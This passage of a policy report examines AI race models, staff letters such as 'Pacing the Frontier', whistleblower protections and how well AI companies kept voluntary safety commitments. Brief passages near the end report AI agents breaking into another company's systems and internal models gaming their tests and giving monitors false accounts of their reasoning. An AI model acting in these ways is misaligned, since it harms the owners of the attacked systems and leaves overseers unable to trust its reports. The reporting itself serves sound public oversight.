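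Safety spreads through the population only under a stricter condition, which is that safe developers earn more on average than unsafe ones when half of their possible rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Adding up each row gives 1/2 > 3s × (1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between the two boundaries, safety is better for the developers as a group, but they still end up unsafe.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent, and 1 − 1/4.5, or 78 per cent:

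| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Better for the developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

At 60 per cent, for example, two safe developers earn 0.5 each. One of them can earn 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 by switching, so it does. Its rival then earns nothing unless it also switches, in which case both earn 0.3.

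In the upper part of the band, where p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 per cent here, a developer would stay safe if it were sure that its rival would too. At 70 per cent, for example, turning unsafe against a safe rival would earn it 0.45 instead of 0.5. Between 67 and 78 per cent, developers therefore mainly need to reassure each other, and an industry agreement with good monitoring might be enough. Between 33 and 67 per cent, a developer gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely.

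The band gets wider as more developers join. With five, its upper boundary rises to 94 per cent, because an otherwise safe group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. Han and colleagues also modelled developers that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy often supports cooperation in long games, but it doesn't change the boundaries when the prize is within quick reach, since an unsafe developer can win before its rival's retaliation matters.

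If the prize is very far away, the problem can reverse, because developers then care mostly about what they earn along the way and may be more cautious than is good for them as a group. With the values Han and colleagues use, and no monitoring, developers that copy each other tend to stay safe once p passes 25 per cent, although they would all earn more by taking risks until it reaches 50 per cent. So a rule that helps near the end of a race could do harm near the start. This resembles the worry that early regulation slows developers at the wrong time, though the loss here is profit rather than a chance to do safety research.

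### When punishing every risk goes too far

Punishing unsafe developers is the obvious remedy for the band. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues model a safe developer that can slow an unsafe rival but loses some of its own speed in doing so. It might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it.

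If punishment slows the unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins. This helps when the risk is in the band. But the punisher also wins when the risk is only 10 per cent, so developers learn to be safe even though they would all be better off taking the risk. Two unsafe developers would earn 1.5 × 0.9/2 = 0.675 each, and two safe ones earn 0.5 each, so punishment has cut their earnings by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

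Rewards avoid the problem, because a developer that helps safe rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, makes safety more attractive in the band without stopping anyone from taking small risks below it. However, safe developers that give no rewards always do better than those that give them, so companies are unlikely to keep rewarding rivals. Punishment also works in more situations, because it can reduce unsafe behaviour even when it harms the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

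The over-regulation result depends heavily on whose losses the model counts. The model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also examined disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, and the band near a large prize stayed the same. Neither version includes losses to people outside the race.

The lower boundary falls a lot when harm to outsiders is counted. If a disaster does h times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, the boundary becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s at 1.5 and h at 9, it drops from 33 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Punishing a developer that runs a 20 per cent risk would then be a clear improvement, although by the original measure it would be over-regulation. Outsiders may also benefit from getting AI sooner, which would push the boundary back up. The warning about over-regulation is therefore sound for ordinary products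 whose failures mostly hurt their makers, but much weaker for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

To punish only the right risks, a regulator would need to know p and s in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a way around this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before a race, each developer can offer to sign a safety agreement, which takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then cuts corners faces a penalty, but one that openly refuses to sign does not. Most developers willing to sign also stop being safe if their rival won't sign.

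Whether developers sign then depends on the risk. At a 60 per cent risk, two signers earn 0.5 each, while any other pair ends up unsafe and earns 0.3 each, so developers do better by signing. At 10 per cent, two signers still earn 0.5 each, but a pair without an agreement earns 0.675 each, so developers do better by refusing. The regulator therefore doesn't have to estimate the risk.

This works only if developers lose by breaking the agreement. At a 60 per cent risk, a developer that signs and secretly cuts corners against an honest rival earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would earn by keeping its word. If an outside institution reduces the cheater's speed by 1, the cheater moves at 0.5 while its honest rival moves at 1, and the cheater loses the race. Rivals can also punish the cheater, but if slowing it by 1 also slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheater wins. Han and colleagues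 find that cheats appear when punishment is this inefficient.

The result therefore supports part of the industry-led view, since companies can decide for themselves whether to commit. But someone has to be able to punish those that break their commitments. The White House accord is voluntary but has no such penalty. Han (2022) compares the three policies in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* and shows that unsafe behaviour dominates the band when there are no sanctions. Voluntary agreements with sanctions greatly reduce it without the over-regulation that blanket punishment causes.

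Developers' freedom to refuse an agreement is a weakness when outsiders bear most of the harm. At a 20 per cent risk, two developers earn 0.6 each without an agreement and 0.5 with one, so they refuse to sign, even if the public wants them to. The model also covers only two developers at a time. In a group of six, a single refusal would leave the other five to either accept a disadvantage or abandon their own precautions. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work.

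### How sharing the prize changes the race

Penalties make cutting safety less attractive, while the Windfall Clause would make losing the race less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so that the winner gives away a share t of the prize. Developers may somewhat dislike the recipients, so a number g measures how bad they think the donation is, from 0 (as good as winning themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

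With the clause, a successful AI is worth 1 − t × g to the winner. A loser is still worse off than the winner, but only by (1 − t) × e, because both benefit equally from the part given away. What matters for safety is how large this difference is compared with the winner's prize, so the new enmity is

(1 − t) × e/(1 − t × g).

The leader's safety is the capability gap divided by this smaller number. With a gap of 0.2, an original enmity of 0.5 and g at 0.2, the results are:

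| Share given away | New enmity | Leader's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the leader gives away two-thirds of the prize but is still more than twice as well off as in the first row, because it no longer runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The 10 per cent row is closer to the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, whose example company would pay just under a tenth of its profit. At that rate, the clause does little for safety, though it could be a starting point for spreading wealth. To calm a race, it would need to take most of the prize.

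Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous because of more teams, more enmity or smaller gaps between teams. They also find that developers often have more reason to join after learning one another's capabilities, which complicates the claim that institutions must come before anyone knows who is ahead. A leader with a small gap needs the deal because its rival is forcing it to take risks. If the gap in the example were 0.5, the leader would already be fully safe, and the clause would only cost it money. So the claim is right about a leader with a comfortable margin but probably wrong about one that is only slightly ahead.

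Bova and colleagues argue that developers wouldn't leave the clause during the race, because most would prefer even an imperfect clause to none. But the winner gains nothing more from keeping its promise once its AI has worked. If its rivals expect it to break the promise, enmity stays at 0.5 and the leader's safety at 0.4. The clause also takes effect only if every developer signs, so one company can block it by refusing. Both problems leave a role for a public authority, even though the contract is voluntary.

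### When developers can respond to each other

Recent models are closer to the argument of late 2026, because some of them let developers slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximizing companies would slow AI to a safe pace without government help. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. While the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good.

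The simplest version assumes a constant annual risk of disaster. Suppose that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both companies raced, and that safety research moves half as fast as the companies can. Keeping pace with safety research would cut profit growth to 5 per cent. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both companies do better at the safe pace if the annual risk of disaster is above 5 per cent.

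Even so, each company might race if it expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the risk is low and that racing can't be stable when the risk is high. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do. This result is the strongest support for the industry-led view in any of these models, because a credible public agreement could change those expectations without any penalty. But it assumes two companies that each expect a disaster to end their profits, and it doesn't guarantee restraint at low or middling risk, where even a small annual chance of disaster could be intolerable to everyone else.

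Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less by waiting for it. People who want developers to show voluntary restraint therefore have a reason to support alignment research, and moving researchers into policy could make that restraint harder. But racing can remain a stable outcome in this model even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about who is ahead makes a race fiercer when nobody can respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different but compatible conclusion, that when everyone can respond, information about who is cheating helps to sustain an agreement. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break the agreement. Embedded evaluators who could reveal a hidden lead would reduce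 that temptation. A regulator might therefore want evaluators to confirm that companies are keeping to their limits without publishing exactly how capable each unreleased model is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest to move first and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival will certainly build advanced AI, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever builds it. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, the developer can expect 80 from going first and nothing from going second. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it gives the developer no reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk does give a reason to wait, because both companies can stop and avoid the catastrophe. The models differ on whether a developer that holds back can expect its rival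 to do the same. An enforceable rule is one way to make that expectation reasonable.

Governments may be harder to persuade than companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as depending on its own AI capability minus some fraction of its rival's. If the fraction is 1 and both countries add 10 units of capability, neither becomes more secure, but a country that stopped alone would fall 10 units behind. Both therefore do as little alignment work as they can. In this model, a national law would not stop the race between countries and might do little more than weaken the country that passed it.

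*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three incentives that call for different remedies: a developer's impatience, its disregard for the danger it creates for others, and its desire to beat a rival. Sharing the prize mostly reduces the desire to beat a rival. Making companies pay for harm to outsiders would reduce their disregard for danger to others. Impatience would remain even if a company had no rivals.

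### People who played the game

Researchers have begun to test whether people behave as the models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game in which each player chooses "safe" or "unsafe" in every round before seeing the other's choice. The unsafe option always gives a higher payoff in that round, but each time a player chooses it, that player's private risk of a disaster increases. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

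*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people responded to their opponent's previous choice and chose "unsafe" more often when they were behind. This fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the follower's willingness to take risks limits how safe the leader can be. It also suggests that regulators should watch companies that are struggling to keep up, even if their models are less capable. The stakes in a laboratory game are tiny, though, and a player who loses hasn't endangered anyone.

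In *Humans Are More Diverse*, frontier language models played the same game and adopted more extreme strategies than people did. Simulations with AI players may therefore be a poor substitute for experiments with people when a government wants to predict how companies would react to a rule.

### What the models leave out

All the models assume that safety work slows developers down, but some alignment research also makes products easier to sell, so companies will do it even in a fierce race. The models also assume that the level of safety or risk is known. Real developers can't tell whether their safety is 0.4 or 0.9, and they may race because they think the danger is small. In that case, better measurement could help as much as a penalty. In the model by Han and colleagues, for example, developers that learned the chance of losing everything was 80 per cent rather than 20 would switch to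 safe development without any regulation.

The penalties in Han and colleagues' model also differ from most real ones because they slow the offender down, and speed decides who wins. A fine may not slow a company down, and a company close to an enormous prize might simply pay it. Blocking a training run is much closer to the penalty in the model.

Developers in these models don't lobby, although Bova and colleagues list lobbying among the things developers do in real races. A company that can influence the penalty may gain more by doing so than by obeying the rule. If lobbyists reduced the sanction for a broken pledge from 1 to 0.1, a developer that broke its pledge would move at a speed of 1.4, beat an honest rival and earn 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 at a 60 per cent risk, compared with 0.5 for keeping the pledge. The models show that someone has to enforce a pledge, but they assume that the enforcer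 will be competent and independent, which critics of early regulation doubt.

In these models, each developer acts as one person. A real company employs researchers who may disagree with its chosen level of safety, refuse to work on a model, report a danger or leave for a competitor. If enough of them did, the company would lose some of the speed it hoped to gain by cutting safety. In Han and colleagues' model, if departures reduced an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 1.1, the risk at which safety spreads without regulation would fall from 78 to 70 per cent. Researchers could also strengthen the incentive to cut safety, if the most ambitious ones preferred to work wherever they could build the most capable model soonest.

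## What each side assumes about individual researchers

A company can't train a frontier model unless enough skilled people agree to do the work. Supporters and critics of early regulation tend to make different assumptions about those people, although they rarely state them.

Those who favor industry leadership first assume that able researchers care about safety and will act on it once they understand the problem. On this view, researchers know far more than any official and resent outside rules as interference, so a government that wants safe AI should try to persuade them. Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers in 2001 rested on a similar assumption. Those who favor regulation first assume that researchers may care just as much, but that employers, pay and competition decide what gets built, as Hibbard argued in 2003. On this view, if a worried researcher refuses to work on a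 model, a colleague will finish it, so only outside rules change the result.

Both sides can accept that researchers care about safety, so evidence that they do doesn't settle the disagreement. The sides differ on whether that concern changes what a company does, and on how researchers react to orders.

### Persuading researchers or compelling them

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined the second of these questions in the most detail. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), he distinguished extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and company policies, require, forbid, reward or penalize certain designs. They generally rest on the assumption that researchers would otherwise choose worse designs, so they need a way to check compliance and punish offenders. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to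 build safe AI. For example, a respected colleague might argue for it, or a research community might come to look down on careless work.

Baum warned that people's reactions can decide whether an extrinsic measure succeeds. Most dog owners obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, though the police rarely enforce these laws. But some people think a constitutional ban on flag burning in the United States would lead people to burn more flags in protest. Similarly, a badly received AI law could be worse than no law.

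According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Baum fears that researchers will look for ways around the rules. The review also lists a slightly manipulative intrinsic measure from his work, which is to get researchers to say publicly that they care about safety and then remind them when they act otherwise. The discomfort of that contradiction may lead them to believe what they said.

Baum borrowed his examples from other fields because there was little research on AI to draw on, and they only partly fit frontier AI. A flag burner can defy the law alone, but an engineer who resents a limit on large training runs can't defy it without an employer's data centre. Resentment matters more when a rule depends on researchers' judgement. If a law requires a company to look for dangerous abilities in its model, a hostile researcher can run the easiest tests and write an acceptable report,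 while a willing one will keep looking until she finds something. Chip counts and waiting periods can therefore work despite some resentment, but safety assessments need researchers who believe in them.

### What researchers tell surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, probably the largest survey of the group. They wanted to know whether researchers' views are reflected in technology companies' priorities and in the public debate, which they describe as dominated by a few powerful voices. It's reasonable to ask the same about the dispute over regulation, since most of the researchers whom journalists quote work for a handful of companies.

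Earlier surveys by the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences whether safety research should have a higher priority. About half of 352 respondents thought it should in 2016, as did 69 per cent of 738 in 2022 and 70 per cent of 2,778 in 2023. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry about safety may have been more likely to respond.

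These results support the claim that researchers care, but the question was about research, not regulation. Someone could want much more alignment research and still agree with Yudkowsky's early view that Congress would only get in the way. Most researchers who think the subject deserves more attention must also be working on something else, since only about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, according to the headcount posted on LessWrong. This fits the second picture, though some of them may think other people are better suited to the work.

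### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

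A copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 (47 per cent) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The 330 at OpenAI would be 11 per cent of the roughly 3,000 people it employed in 2025, and a smaller share if it has grown since. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, but not all are researchers, since some are recruiters and sales staff.

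The letter had support from executives. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also published its own statement, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world may need to pace AI at some point. Because of this support, the letter can't show that staff can force a company to do something it dislikes. But it gives some support to the second picture, because even people who run the laboratories say that competition prevents them from slowing down alone.

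### Why the signatories disagree

Seventy of the signatories added comments, and some want incompatible things. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments alone and wants binding oversight now. Both could sign the statement because it doesn't specify who should build the tools or who should decide when to use them.

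Schulman's other reason for signing was to help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher at Google who privately wants a slowdown may assume that her counterparts at OpenAI don't, and they may assume the same about her. A public list of names corrects both mistakes. This could matter a great deal if companies would slow down once they expected their rivals to, as they do in some race models, but much less if each company still gained by cheating.

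The signatories also disagree about the pace. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think it is dangerous yet but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. His colleague Luke Bennett thinks there is nothing to lose from slowing down together. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but would rather have a careful plan than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, makes a similar case and warns against arbitrary thresholds that miss real risks and stifle innovation.

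Some of the comments address the claim that regulation distracts from safety research. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google that works on overseeing AI, wants the option of more time because his field needs more research to make its methods robust. Ethan Perez, an alignment team leader at Anthropic, writes that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that at some point they will need longer. Both do the kind of work that regulation is said to interrupt, and both asked the government to help them get more time for it. Alignment researchers who disagreed with them may not have signed.

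Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one. He opposes regulatory capture and distrusts what governments might do with such a powerful technology, but thinks they need to understand what is coming. His colleague Joshua Achiam hopes the new powers won't be "expansive or excessive". Some signatories therefore share opponents' worries about regulation but have decided that being unprepared would be worse.

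### Resignations and protests

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement in July and publicly quit the company in early September. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wrote on social media that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". One former colleague said in a staff chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and another thought he had only said what they had all been saying. Workers at OpenAI, Google and Meta also discussed his posts, and some employees urged their executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

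That same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on Saturday Amodei published his first appeal for pacing. Coxon may have affected the timing, but researchers throughout the industry were already alarmed because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The executives also had reasons not to slow down that a resignation couldn't remove. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Chinese developers had competitive models, and the companies feared that agreeing to slow down together might break antitrust law.

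Coxon wasn't the first to leave. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were quitting in protest or publicly warning about their own technology. A resignation can draw attention to what someone knows, but it leaves the company with one fewer employee who will object.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Insiders were concerned that training with rewards can teach a model to cheat on its tests, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes gave false explanations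 of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

More than two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree. Their testimony is still valuable because outsiders can't examine unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson telling Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. This shows some willingness to give up speed, but not that employees caused the delay, and training did not stop altogether as some staff wanted.

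Google is a longer-running example of what staff can achieve without a law. In 2018, thousands of employees petitioned against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to make drone strikes more effective, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to work on AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that pledge in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). In April 2026, more than 560 employees, about two-fifths of them from the AI division, again asked the company to refuse classified military work.

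The 2018 protest at Google is good evidence that employees can sometimes change what a company does. It also shows that the change may not last, since Google could reverse its decision about seven years later without anyone's permission. A later government that wanted the weapons might have repealed a law just as soon, but that would have required a public vote.

### Can recruits spread good practice?

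Amodei asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. That gives those employers a reason to copy the practice without a regulator requiring it.

This pressure should work best for practices that are easy to see and cheap to copy. Suppose a practice attracts ten researchers whom a rival also wanted, each worth $10 million a year to it. Copying the practice would then be worth up to $100 million a year to the rival. It should be willing to spend $30 million on a new testing team, but it won't accept a delay that costs it $1 billion. Recruits might therefore spread published safety policies throughout the industry but have little effect on how fast anyone trains the next model.

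Zvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the capability race too. His objection also applies to the company's recruits, because they don't only do safety work. Nicholas Joseph, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude. In his comment, he writes that models do more of this work every month, that this has significantly sped up the company's progress, and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. He may well make Anthropic more careful, but he also helps it produce the models that its competitors have to match.

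Recruitment by more careful companies can also leave the less careful ones with fewer people who object. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers would speak up about a dangerous project and 15 of them leave for a more responsible employer, only 15 of the remaining 85 would speak up, or about 18 per cent, down from 30 per cent. Anthropic's large share of the July signatories would fit such sorting, although its staff may also have found it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed.

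Amodei's argument is most convincing when a rival badly needs the people it is losing and can win them back without giving up much. Zvi's is stronger for practices that would make a company lose its place in the race, which are the ones that supporters of binding rules care about most.

### Shares, careers and bargaining power

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest over several years, so anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. A hypothetical researcher with $10 million in shares, $6 million of it unvested, would lose that $6 million by quitting, and her employer would probably replace her. A law that slowed every developer and took 10 per cent off the company's value would cost her $1 million. She could sincerely support the law and still keep her job, because the law would cost her less than quitting and would also bind her employer's rivals.

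This helps to explain how people can warn about a race and still work in it. Their shares may nevertheless affect their judgement. A law that halved the company's value would cost the same researcher $5 million, which might make her more receptive to arguments against it. Some sources told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, but employees with shares also have a milder version of this conflict.

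Scarce researchers might get further by bargaining together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, a company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required, because they are nearly irreplaceable. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions. The post counts audits, whistleblower protections and the staffing of safety teams among these conditions, and suggests that automated AI research would also qualify because it threatens researchers' jobs. Employees could still strike over other safety issues, but the company could legally fire them for striking.

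The post also suggests that staff could make agreements their employers can't. Negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. If OpenAI's managers wanted a model design that was harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build one first, OpenAI's researchers could ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would also refuse to build it.

Such an agreement would have the same weakness as one between companies, because it wouldn't restrain a laboratory whose staff hadn't joined, particularly one in another country. It would also need enough researchers to give up the chance to work on the most exciting model in the field. But it would make a refusal harder to ignore, because a manager who can replace one researcher may not be able to replace a whole team.

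### Protecting people who speak up

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account. The Hill reported that they complained of broad confidentiality agreements that prevented them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked developers not to forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. OpenAI had dissolved one of its most prominent safety teams before the letter appeared, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

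Many employees still prefer not to give their names:

| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous | Position of company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing, 2024 | 13 | 46% | The letter criticized their companies |
| Military use of Google's AI, April 2026 | Over 560 | About 33% | The letter asked Google's chief executive to refuse the work |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% | Several leaders signed |

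The first letter has too few signatories for its percentage to mean much, and people have other reasons to stay anonymous, such as avoiding online abuse. But the pattern is what one would expect if employees feel safer when their bosses agree with them. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names even from a mild statement that Amodei had signed.

A law that protects whistleblowers is extrinsic in Baum's terms, but the researcher is unlikely to resent it, because it restrains the company and leaves her free to act on motives she already has. Legislators can write such a law without knowing what a safe model looks like, because it only has to ensure that someone who thinks a model is unsafe can tell the authorities without losing her job.

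California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial public danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer who trains a model but doesn't manage its risks may not be protected. The state's general whistleblower law would still cover an engineer who reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but a company can train a dangerous model without breaking any law.

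Whistleblower protection does more when there are other rules for a company to break. If a law required a company to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, an employee could report that her team had started on day 20. Under a voluntary promise, she could only report that the company had abandoned the promise. The official who receives the report also needs the authority to act on it. Otherwise, whistleblowers have to hope that bad publicity will make the company stop.

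### Does talk of regulation put researchers off?

Since the summer of 2026, talk of regulation seems to have given researchers more leverage than it has lost in goodwill, at least among those who already worry about safety. More than a thousand people asked a government to prepare for restrictions on their own industry. When Axios reported in November that staff were alarmed, Representative Casar said the public should hear directly from those employees. From January his party can invite them to testify before congressional committees without needing 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. It is harder for a manager to ignore an employee whose warning might lead to a hearing or a statute.

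This doesn't refute Baum's warning. A researcher who resented regulation had no reason to sign the July statement, and many signatories might turn against a law once they had to comply with it. Their comments suggest they would resent, for example, arbitrary thresholds or rules that let American developers fall behind. Safety researchers would have a particular grievance if a law made them spend months on tests they considered useless. Legislators could reduce that risk by asking the people who run the tests which ones have found real problems, and by letting the regulator replace the rest.

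Researchers' leverage may also be temporary. Their threat to walk out works because companies can't train models without them. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in July that he no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions. If models take over most of the research, companies will need far fewer people's consent, and researchers who want binding limits will lose much of their power to demand them.

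## What AI companies' voluntary commitments have achieved

When staff win a concession from an AI company, it is usually a promise, like the one Google made about weapons in 2018 and dropped in 2025. The industry-led view relies heavily on such promises. If developers keep them even when doing so is very expensive, governments can safely wait to write binding rules. The leading companies have made public safety commitments since 2023, so it is now possible to check how well they have kept them.

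### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to test new models for dangers before release, with help from outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

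*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

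These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero. It may have a decent reason not to publish, since the details could help attackers. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which aren't frontier developers. But all 16 companies had made the promise to the public, which two years later couldn't tell whether most of them had kept it.

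At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the more specific promise that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define what level of severe risk was intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed these commitments and pointed out that its own policy, from September 2023, had been the first of its kind. It also wanted governments to enforce transparency about such plans.

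SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the 65 criteria it used, which were drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

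The number of frameworks grew from one to twelve in about two years, which is an achievement for a voluntary process. But most of the twelve left out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, which was to specify the level of capability that would make the company pause.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise about when it would stop training or deploying models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous capability and listed the safeguards a model needed at each one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the 2024 revision, quotes the company as saying it maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

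A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and regular reports on risk.

The competitive argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, its rivals will carry on, and the world will get the same capabilities a few months later from a company with weaker safeguards. The earlier policy already contained an exception for cases where rivals were less cautious, and the new version widened it.

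The argument is sound if rivals really would carry on. But it applies whenever the race is close, as it is now among American companies, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead might never take effect. Every company near the front could give the same reason, and all of them would keep going.

Anthropic was open about the change, and an honest conditional promise is more useful to a government than an unconditional one the company doesn't expect to keep. But the industry's best-known pledge lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic withdrew it without asking anyone's permission, and as far as is publicly known, the pledge never halted a training run.

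### The pauses and delays of 2026

By the end of that summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding work back, although no law required them to.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

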